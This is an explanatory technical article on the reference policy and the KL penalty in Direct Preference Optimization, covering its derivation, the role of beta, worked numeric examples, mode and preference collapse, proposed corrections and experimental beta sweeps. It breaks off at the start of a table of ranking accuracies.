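# The KL penalty and the reference policy in Direct Preference Optimization

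## What are the reference policy and the KL penalty, and how does DPO use them?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgements that one response is better than another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the usual way to train on such judgements. During training, DPO compares the model with a second model that never changes, called the reference policy. DPO's loss also contains a coefficient, beta (β), which comes from a penalty on the divergence between the two models.

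DPO is still in use. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on post-training, names Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, all from 2025, among the models whose developers used DPO or a combination that includes it. (He also thinks it is a route to a solid model rather than to the best one.)

### From a language model to a learned reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response, written $\pi(y|x)$. Researchers use the reinforcement learning term "policy" for a model viewed as a probability distribution over responses. The probabilities of whole responses are tiny, so calculations use their logarithms, which add up across tokens. A log-probability of −40, which is ordinary for a response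 of a few dozen tokens, means a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-18}$.

Pretraining fits the model to text in general. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on demonstrations of a particular task, typically prompts with responses that people wrote, and raises the log-probability of those responses. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives three reasons why this falls short of what people want. SFT doesn't distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as a poorly chosen synonym. It also pushes the model to imitate the poor examples in the data. And when the model generates text, it has to continue its own output instead of the human writing it trained on, which can make it perform worse.

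Comparisons get closer to what people want. A labeller reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one, which gives a preference pair made up of the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues first asked for absolute scores (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019), but people struggled to score consistently, and comparisons were almost as useful in synthetic tests. Comparisons are noisy too. When researchers on the summarisation project labelled the same pairs, they agreed only about 73% of the time.

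The Bradley–Terry model is a simple account of this noise. It assumes that each response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. The DPO derivation depends on this property.

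RLHF first uses the Bradley–Terry model to learn a reward. Stiennon and colleagues took a copy of the fine-tuned model, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to minimise $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the labelled pairs. RLHF then trains the policy with reinforcement learning, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

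### The KL penalty

A learned reward is a rough proxy, and a policy that maximises it alone can become useless. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as the reward for continuing passages from novels. They noted that optimising this reward without constraint would produce incoherent text, so they penalised the policy for moving away from the model it started as.

The measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions:

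$$\text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right], \qquad \text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. With natural logarithms, both divergences are measured in nats. Both are zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Estimating the reverse KL requires responses sampled from $\pi$, and estimating the forward KL requires responses sampled from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

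The two directions penalise different changes. Suppose the reference gives two responses a probability of one half each, and training moves them to 0.99 and 0.01. The reverse KL is then 0.64 nats and the forward KL is 1.61. If training pushes the second response further towards zero, the reverse KL levels off at about 0.69, while the forward KL grows without limit. So a policy can abandon responses the reference would give with only a modest increase in reverse KL, but the reverse KL becomes large if the policy gives substantial probability to responses that the reference almost never produces. In *Lecture 10* of the same course, Lambert points out that SFT minimises a forward KL, measured from the distribution of its training data, whereas the RLHF penalty is a reverse KL. From here on, "KL" alone means the reverse direction.

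With the penalty, the RLHF objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]$ is the average reward of the policy's own responses. Both terms are averages over the prompts in the dataset, and a larger β means a stronger penalty. The reference is usually the SFT model. Training also starts from that model, so the penalty begins at zero. Estimating it is cheap during reinforcement learning, because the policy is generating responses anyway: score the same tokens under both models and subtract the log-probabilities. In the usual arrangement, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the penalty applies token by token and the reward arrives at the end of the response.

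Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β to keep their sentiment model's KL divergence from the reference policy at 10 nats, on continuations of about 24 tokens. That is roughly 0.4 nats per token, so a typical token in the model's output was about 1.5 times as probable under the trained policy as under the reference.

The KL penalty is mainly there to keep the policy close to text on which the reward model is reliable. The reward model was trained on particular responses, many of them sampled from the reference policy or something close to it, and its scores on very different text are extrapolation. The penalty also preserves variety. Without it, a policy can maximise reward by producing only the highest-scoring response to each prompt. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) calls this failure distribution collapse, and treats the penalised objective as a form of Bayesian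 updating in which the reference is the prior and the reward is the evidence. Ziegler and colleagues had a further reason for the penalty. Their labellers judged only style, so they relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic.

These reasons are weaker when the reward doesn't come from a learned model. Lambert reports that many recent recipes, such as GLM-5 and Kimi K3 from 2026, get the reward from an automatic check of the answer and have no KL penalty towards a reference policy. The reasons still apply to DPO because it learns from preference pairs.

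### Solving the objective and reading it backwards

The penalised objective has an exact solution. Take a single prompt and write the KL out as an average over the policy's own responses:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\pi(y|x) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big].$$

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum. Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, the three terms combine into a single logarithm:

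$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

This is almost a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the denominator. The only obstacle is that the denominator, summed over all responses, does not generally equal 1, so it isn't a probability distribution. Call that sum $Z(x)$ (the "partition function") and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

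The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, we only need to minimise the KL term. By Gibbs' inequality, that term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. This shifts probability from low-reward responses to high-reward ones, and β controls how sharply.

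Ziegler and colleagues wrote down this formula in 2019, but they could not use it directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Their model had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so for a 24-token continuation the sum has about $10^{113}$ terms. To compare their trained policies with the optimum, they sampled a large number of continuations from the reference and reweighted them by $e^{r/\beta}$, but this required too much computation at larger KL values. Reinforcement learning was the practical way to approach $\pi^*$, though it was computationally demanding. The PPO set-up of Stiennon and colleagues used a policy, a reward model and a value network of equal size, plus the reference.

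Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in the other direction. If a reward determines an optimal policy, then an optimal policy also reveals the reward that it is optimal for. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\big(\log Z(x) + \log\pi^*(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big).$$

The intractable $Z(x)$ is still there. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share the same $Z(x)$ and it cancels:

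$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}.$$

Rafailov and colleagues prove that dropping $Z(x)$ loses nothing useful. Two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy, so we can't distinguish them using preference data and don't need to in order to find the optimal policy.

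Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the same equation in a form that makes the role of the reference easier to see:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi^*(y_l|x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

The optimal policy starts from the reference's log-odds between the two responses and adds the reward difference divided by β.

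One step remains. Nobody knows $\pi^*$, so DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place and adjusts the weights θ to make the observed preferences as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. Write $h_\theta(x,y) = \log\pi_\theta(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ for the log-ratio of a response, meaning how far training has raised or lowered it. The DPO loss, averaged over the pairs in the dataset, is then

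$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The DPO loss has the same form as the loss for a reward model. β times the log-ratio takes the place of the learned reward, so it is called the implicit reward. The margin is the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and the scaled margin is β times the margin, which is the expression inside σ.

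### One pair in numbers

Take a pair partway through training, with β = 0.1 (the default of Rafailov and colleagues):

| Response | Log-probability, policy | Log-probability, reference | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −40 | −42 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Rejected | −45 | −44 | −1 | −0.1 |

The margin is 2 − (−1) = 3 and the scaled margin is 0.3. The implied probability that a labeller picks the preferred response is σ(0.3), about 57%, and the loss is −log 0.574, about 0.55. Before the first update the policy and the reference were the same model, so the margin was 0 and the loss was log 2, about 0.69.

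The reference policy already made the preferred response $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as probable as the rejected one, but this did not count toward the DPO score, which measures only the change from the reference.

The gradient for this pair shows what the next update does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-0.3)\,\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}.$$

A training step goes against this gradient, so it raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The reference does not appear in the fraction and acts only through the weight σ(−0.3), about 0.43, which shrinks as the scaled margin grows. It therefore affects the size of each pair's gradient but not its direction, which depends only on the current policy. The weight seems to matter a lot in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a baseline that raises one probability and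 lowers the other without this weight, and on summarisation it produced long strings of the word "when".

### What the derivation assumes

The argument from the penalised objective to the DPO loss uses four premises:

- **Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.** Some reward function exists whose differences give the log-odds of every choice.
- **The policy class contains π\*.** Rafailov and colleagues solve the objective over all possible distributions. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) states the link between reward and optimal policy for a tabular policy, one with a separate parameter for every combination of prompt and response. A neural network has far fewer parameters than that.
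- **The reference gives every response a probability above zero.** Otherwise some log-ratios are undefined. (β must also be above zero.)
- **The data determine the reward of every response.** The formula for $\pi^*$ uses $r(x,y)$ for all $y$, including responses that no labeller ever compared with anything. The DPO loss constrains only the responses in its pairs.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar list, but states the last premise as a requirement that preferences come from the same distribution as the training data. Yang and colleagues argue that there is also a hidden premise, that $\pi^*$ must make the preferred response more probable than the rejected one. The algebra works without this premise, because the equation for the reward difference holds whichever response $\pi^*$ favours, even when the reference favours the rejected response so strongly that $\pi^*$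 does too.

The DPO loss contains no KL term. In the original objective, β multiplies the KL divergence, but in the loss it scales a margin, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. For each preference pair, a training step needs four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference. The reference log-probabilities never change, so one can compute them once and store them, which cuts peak memory by about half, according to Lambert. The policy also generates no text during training, which estimating the reverse KL would require.

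The policy can therefore move far from the reference without changing the loss. If both of the policy's log-probabilities in the table fall by 10, to −50 and −55, the preferred response becomes about 3,000 times less probable than under the reference and the rejected one about 60,000 times less probable, but the margin is still 3 and the loss is still 0.55. Rafailov and colleagues measured the KL separately in their sentiment experiment, evaluating each policy on test prompts after every 100 training steps.

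## What does beta control in theory?

In the penalised objective, β sets how far the ideal policy $\pi^*$ lies from the reference. In the DPO loss, it also sets the margin at which the loss on a pair stops falling and changes how strongly each pair affects the weights at each training step. In their survey of preference methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training.

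### How far the ideal policy lies from the reference

Take a prompt with only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The ideal policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. At β = 1 the products are 1.36, 2.22 and 0.2, which sum to 3.78, so the ideal probabilities are about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. Other values of β give:

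| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 1.15 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 1.53 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 1.80 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | about $10^{-9}$ | 2.00 | 1.20 |

β works here as a temperature. At high values the ideal policy is nearly the reference, and as β falls it concentrates on the response with the highest reward. This isn't the temperature that users set when they sample from a model. Lowering the sampling temperature sharpens the whole distribution, including whatever the reference already favoured, whereas lowering β amplifies only the reward.

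As β falls, B takes nearly all the probability and the KL approaches an upper limit of −log 0.3, or 1.20 nats. The limit is much higher for real text. If the best response has a log-probability of −40 under the reference, the limit is 40 nats. When β is large, the KL is approximately the variance of the reward under the reference divided by $2\beta^2$, so halving β quadruples it.

β is therefore a price on divergence and not a limit on it. Moving from the policy in the β = 0.5 row to the one in the β = 0.1 row gains 0.2 of reward and adds about 0.6 nats of KL. At a price of 0.5 per nat that costs 0.3, which is too much. At 0.1 per nat it costs 0.06, which is worth paying. How much KL a given price buys depends on the rewards for each prompt, and if every response has the same reward, the ideal policy equals the reference at any β. This is why Ziegler and colleagues had to keep adjusting β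 to hold their model at 10 nats.

A price also needs a currency. Only the ratio $r/\beta$ enters the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. In DPO the Bradley–Terry model fixes the unit, because a reward difference is the log-odds of a labeller's choice. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, give this unit a concrete meaning. Suppose each annotator has an implicit distribution $p^*$ over responses, and picks one response over another with probability proportional to $p^*$. A reward model that fits those choices perfectly then learns $\log p^*$, up to a constant. Substituting this into the formula for the ideal policy gives

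$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,p^*(y|x)^{1/\beta}.$$

At β = 1, the ideal policy is the reference policy multiplied by the annotators' distribution and rescaled to sum to 1. At the default of β = 0.1, the annotators' distribution is raised to the tenth power before multiplying.

A small β also makes $\pi^*$ a worse guide to what training will produce, even in reinforcement learning that optimises the objective directly, because policies that differ a lot from $\pi^*$ can score almost as well. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, writes the objective as a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. A policy 5 nats from $\pi^*$ therefore scores 5 units of reward below it at β = 1, but only half a unit below it at β = 0.1.

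### The margin at which a pair is fitted

Suppose many labellers compare the same two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a fraction $p$ of them prefer $y_1$. Write $m$ for the log-ratio of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$. The average DPO loss on these labels is

$$-p\log\sigma(\beta m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta m).$$

Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\beta\,(p - \sigma(\beta m))$, which is zero when $\sigma(\beta m) = p$. The optimal margin is therefore

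$$m^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If 80% of labellers prefer $y_1$, the log-odds are log 4, about 1.39. At β = 1 the optimal margin is 1.39, so training should multiply the reference policy's odds of $y_1$ over the other response by 4. At β = 0.1 the margin is 13.9 and the multiplier is $4^{10}$, about a million. At β = 0.01 the multiplier is $4^{100}$, about $10^{60}$.

The scaled margin is 1.39 in all three cases, so the implicit reward implies the same 80% preference. With a smaller β, the model's own probabilities have to move further to represent the same labels, but DPO doesn't fit those labels any better. The result looks extreme because the objective is to earn reward rather than to imitate the labellers' 80/20 split. When the KL penalty is 0.1 per nat, a reward difference of 1.39 shifts the log-odds by 1.39/0.1 = 13.9.

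The odds change much less when labellers are almost evenly split. A 51% preference multiplies the odds by about 1.5 at β = 0.1, and by about 55 at β = 0.01. The result is finite only if labellers sometimes disagree, because at $p = 1$ the optimal margin is infinite whatever the value of β.

### The weight of a pair in the gradient

In the gradient for a single labelled pair with margin $m$, the coefficient is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. β appears in it twice, once as a multiplier in front and once inside σ, and the two work against each other. The table gives the whole coefficient at different margins:

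| Margin | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.0049 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.027 | 0.0048 |
| 30 | about $10^{-13}$ | 0.005 | 0.0043 |

When training starts, every margin is zero and the coefficient is β/2. The strongest penalty therefore gives the largest gradient, which is the opposite of what the word "penalty" suggests. By a margin of 3 the coefficients for β = 1 and β = 0.1 are nearly equal, and by a margin of 10 the pair has almost no effect at β = 1. So a larger β pushes harder at first and lets go sooner. (The multiplier in front matters less than the table makes it look, because optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient. The factor inside σ still matters, since it changes the weight of one pair relative to another.)

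The weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$ drops below 0.05 once the scaled margin $\beta m$ passes about 2.9, which corresponds to a margin $m$ of 2.9 at β = 1, 29 at β = 0.1 and 294 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.01, every pair with a margin between −30 and 30 has a weight between 0.43 and 0.57. The reference acts only through this weight, so in that range it hardly affects the update, and DPO comes close to the unweighted baseline that degenerated in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments.

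The weight also levels off when the policy has moved strongly against a label. The margin is then very negative, so the weight approaches 1 and the coefficient approaches β. A mislabelled pair can therefore keep a nearly maximal coefficient while the rest of the data train the policy in the opposite direction.

Saturation alone never stops a margin from growing, because the weight shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the 80% example, the dissenting labels stop the growth. At the optimal margin, the four labels for $y_1$ each have a weight of 0.2 and the one label for $y_2$ has a weight of 0.8, so their opposing gradients cancel.

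### Reward gaps against reference odds

In the ideal policy, a reward gap of Δ between two responses multiplies their reference odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, so equal rewards leave the odds unchanged. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used this relation in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to study when the ideal policy gives substantial probability to every good response. They found that with common settings it often doesn't, even with perfect optimisation.

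One cause is a small β. With β = 0.001, which they describe as common in reinforcement learning, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two otherwise equal responses $e^{100}$ times as probable, a factor of about $10^{43}$. A reward model's scores are surely not accurate enough to justify so large a factor. Raising β restores variety but also makes bad responses more likely. In the table for A, B and C, the policy at β = 10 gives C, the worst response, a probability of 0.18.

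The other cause is the reference policy, and changing β does not remove it. If two responses have equal rewards and the reference makes one 15 times as probable as the other, then so does the ideal policy, at every β. Equal rewards are usual when every correct answer gets a reward of 1 and every wrong answer gets 0. In DPO, two responses have equal rewards when labellers split evenly between them.

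When the less probable response has the higher reward, the two forces oppose each other, and there is one value of β at which they balance:

$$\beta = \frac{r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)}{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}.$$

GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a small simulation with two high-reward regions. One had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of about −4.05, and the other a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of about −5.95. The formula predicts a switch at β ≈ 0.13. In the simulation, the optimised policy switched from the region with the higher reference probability to the one with the higher reward as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10.

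The reference policy's probabilities for two whole responses often differ by far more than this. Suppose $y_2$ is 20 nats less probable than $y_1$ under the reference, and 80% of labellers prefer $y_2$. At β = 0.1, the reward gap adds 13.9 nats to the log-odds of $y_2$, so the ideal policy still makes $y_1$ more than 400 times as probable. $y_2$ becomes the more probable response only when β is below about 0.07. Yang and colleagues assume, without saying so, that the ideal policy favours the preferred response, which is false in cases like this.

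*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes, contrary to GX-Chen and colleagues, that KL regularisation rules out mode collapse. It proves that the ideal policy gives every response a probability above zero, provided that the reference does. The proof is correct, but "above zero" is a very weak guarantee. In the example above, C keeps a probability of about $10^{-9}$ at β = 0.1, so nobody sampling from that policy would ever see it.

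GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. At values of β from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single answer, in most cases 1, which the base model already favoured. With equal rewards, the ideal policy would keep the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so something in the training process must have added to the collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers one explanation, that maximising expected reward itself pushes the policy towards a few outcomes. The KL penalty only opposes that push, so it needs careful tuning. Both works study reinforcement learning, so the training behaviour may not carry over to DPO, although the algebra of the ideal policy does.

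### What happens to minority preferences

When no single response is correct and people's preferences differ, one might want the model to give each response about as often as people prefer it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that KL-penalised training doesn't optimise for this, even with a perfect reward model.

Suppose 60% of labellers prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. The reward gap is log 1.5, so the ideal policy multiplies the reference odds by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. Counting only these two responses, the share that goes to $y_1$ is:

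| Share of $y_1$ under the reference | Ideal share at β = 1 | Ideal share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 87% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |

In the table, the policy reproduces the 60% split only when β = 1 and the reference splits 50/50. Tuning β doesn't recover the 60% split in general. In the 10% row, β ≈ 0.16 would give 60%, but a different pair would need a different value. In the 90% row, no positive β works because the reward can only raise the share above 90%.

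Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the reference is so lopsided that the minority response almost disappears. They argue that this can happen even with the KL penalty in place. Raheja and Pochhi's survey instead attributes preference collapse to removing the penalty, which does make the policy deterministic. To see how common lopsided references are, Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities, using Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. Under the reference, one response's share of the pair's combined probability was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more spread out. They suspect that length is responsible, since a longer response's probability is the product of more token probabilities.

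This is weaker evidence about opinions than it seems. Lopsided odds between two strings don't show that a viewpoint has disappeared, because the same opinion can be worded in a vast number of ways, and a model could give one wording a minute probability while still expressing the opinion often.

### Proposed corrections

Xiao and colleagues asked which regulariser would make the ideal policy match the preferences of the reward model, so that $\pi(y|x) \propto e^{r(x,y)}$. They derived a differential equation that the regulariser must satisfy. The solution is $-\log\pi(y|x)$, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. Its average over the policy's responses is the policy's entropy. The resulting objective is equivalent to the usual one with β = 1 and a uniform reference.

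Without the reference, nothing kept the policy away from gibberish, which makes up most strings of tokens. OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity above 2,300, compared with about 7 with the KL penalty (lower perplexity usually means more natural text). Xiao and colleagues therefore brought the reference back in a conditional version, which uses the entropy term where the reference probability is above a threshold and the KL term where it is below.

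With PPO on Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the conditional version reduced the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. Perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens. Output entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so matching the reward model more closely on pairs didn't make the text more varied. Xiao and colleagues left a DPO version to future work.

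GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and change the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), chooses a threshold for a good response and takes as an anchor $z$ the good response that the reference makes most probable. Every good response $y$ then gets the reward

$$\bar r(x,y) = r(x,z) + \beta\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big).$$

Substituting this reward into the formula for the ideal policy cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ and makes all good responses equally probable. If A and B both count as good in the three-response example, A is the anchor. At β = 0.1, B's reward drops from 2 to about 1.05, and the ideal policy gives A and B half the probability each. MARA thus discards any difference in quality above the threshold, so the choice of threshold matters.

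In the task with 1s and 2s, many MARA runs learned to produce both answers in nearly equal numbers. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat prompts and scored it with a reward model they had not used in training. MARA with the reverse KL scored 1.45, against 1.28 for RLOO, the reinforcement learning method it builds on. The difference is not large relative to the standard errors of about 0.1. The average number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.88 to 4.14, but a measure of diversity in meaning fell slightly, from 0.192 to 0.186. DPO has no separate reward to edit, so it can't use MARA as it stands.

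### Changing beta after training

Finding a good β normally means training one model for each candidate value. The form of the ideal policy suggests a cheaper way. Write $\pi^*_\beta$ for the ideal policy at a given β, take a weighted geometric average of it and the reference, and collect the exponents:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\lambda}\,(\pi^*_\beta)^{\lambda} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\lambda}\,e^{\lambda r/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/(\beta/\lambda)} \;\propto\; \pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}.$$

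The average is also an ideal policy, with a penalty of β/λ. λ = 0 gives the reference and λ = 1 gives the trained policy. The effective β doubles at λ = 0.5 and halves at λ = 2. In the three-response example, averaging the reference with the β = 0.5 row at λ = 0.5 gives probabilities of 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05, which is the β = 1 row.

For DPO, a version of this holds even if the trained policy isn't ideal. Mixing multiplies every margin by λ, and the new penalty coefficient is β/λ, so the scaled margin stays the same. The worked pair with log-ratios of 2 and −1 had a margin of 3 at β = 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the margin is 1.5 and the coefficient is 0.2, so the loss is still 0.55. The mixed policy therefore fits every pair at β/λ exactly as well as the trained policy did at β. Its behavior on responses outside the data also comes from the trained policy, and a fresh training run at β/λ might not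 reproduce that behavior.

Computing the average exactly requires summing over all possible responses. In practice, one can approximate it by taking a weighted average of the two models' logits (the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities) before sampling each token. Liu and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as decoding-time realignment, and ε-DPO mixes logits in the same way during training to adjust β. Generation needs both models in memory and a forward pass through each for every token, but trying another λ requires no training.

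The token-by-token version is only an approximation. Suppose a response is either A alone or B followed by c or d, and both models give A and B equal probability as the first token. After B, the reference splits evenly between c and d, while the trained policy gives c 99%. With λ = 0.5, averaging whole responses gives A a probability of 0.56, because the two models assign the same probability to A but different probabilities to the responses that begin with B. Averaging token by token leaves A at 0.50, because both models have the same first-token probabilities. Zhang describes a similar gap in reinforcement learning, where ideal next-token distributions multiply to the ideal distribution over whole responses only if their accumulated normalising constants are the same for every response.

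## What happens in experiments when beta is changed?

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models with DPO at five values of β. The best values were 0.01 for one model and 0.02 for the other, well below the usual 0.1. Reducing β slightly below its best value made each model worse.

### Sweeps over beta

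One of the two models, Mistral-7B, is the SFT model that Zephyr's developers trained with DPO to make Zephyr, an early open chat model. The other, Tulu-2-7B, is a fine-tuned Llama 2. In every run, the starting model was also the reference. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from different language models, all scored by GPT-4. The highest-scoring response is the preferred one, and the rejected one is picked at random from the other three.

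Liu and colleagues measured quality with AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 judges a model's responses to 804 prompts against GPT-4's own. The score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins, adjusted for length because GPT-4 tends to favour long responses.

| β | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
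| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate |

Mistral-7B scored best at β = 0.01, but at that value Tulu-2-7B scored lower than it had before DPO. At β = 0.005, Tulu-2-7B's output was unusable.

The exact position of each peak is uncertain. With 804 prompts, a win rate of 15% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, before any adjustment for length. Mistral-7B's gain from 14.03 at β = 0.1 to 16.25 at 0.01 is therefore at most suggestive, and the difference between 0.02 and 0.01 is within sampling error. The evidence that β can be too small is much stronger, because sampling error can't explain degenerate text. Liu and colleagues repeated the sweep on a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, which started at 4.82. It scored 5.89 at β = 0.02, 4.91 at 0.01 and 5.52 at 0.005, and degenerated at 0.001. The differences among these scores are also within sampling error.

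A more recent sweep favours small values more clearly. *LSC-DPO* (2026) reports length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores for ordinary DPO of 19.2 at β = 0.01, 10.4 at 0.05, 8.7 at 0.1, 8.3 at 0.3 and 6.6 at 0.8. The win rate without length control fell proportionally more, from 17.7 to 3.9. Methods that adapt β during training also did worse when they started from larger values. The sweep stops at 0.01, so it can't show where lowering β further starts to reduce quality. The main experiments also used 0.01, so the other training settings may suit that value better than the larger ones.

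### Why the model still ranks pairs wrongly

There are two ways to ask whether a trained model ranks a preference pair correctly. The implicit reward ranks it correctly if training has raised the preferred response relative to the rejected one, so that the margin is positive. The policy itself ranks it correctly if it gives the preferred response the higher probability. Liu and colleagues measured both on UltraFeedback pairs that they had kept out of training. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly:

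| β | Mistral-7B, implicit reward | Mistral-7B, policy | Tulu-2-7B, implicit reward | Tulu-2-7B, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 43.5 | – | 43.9 |
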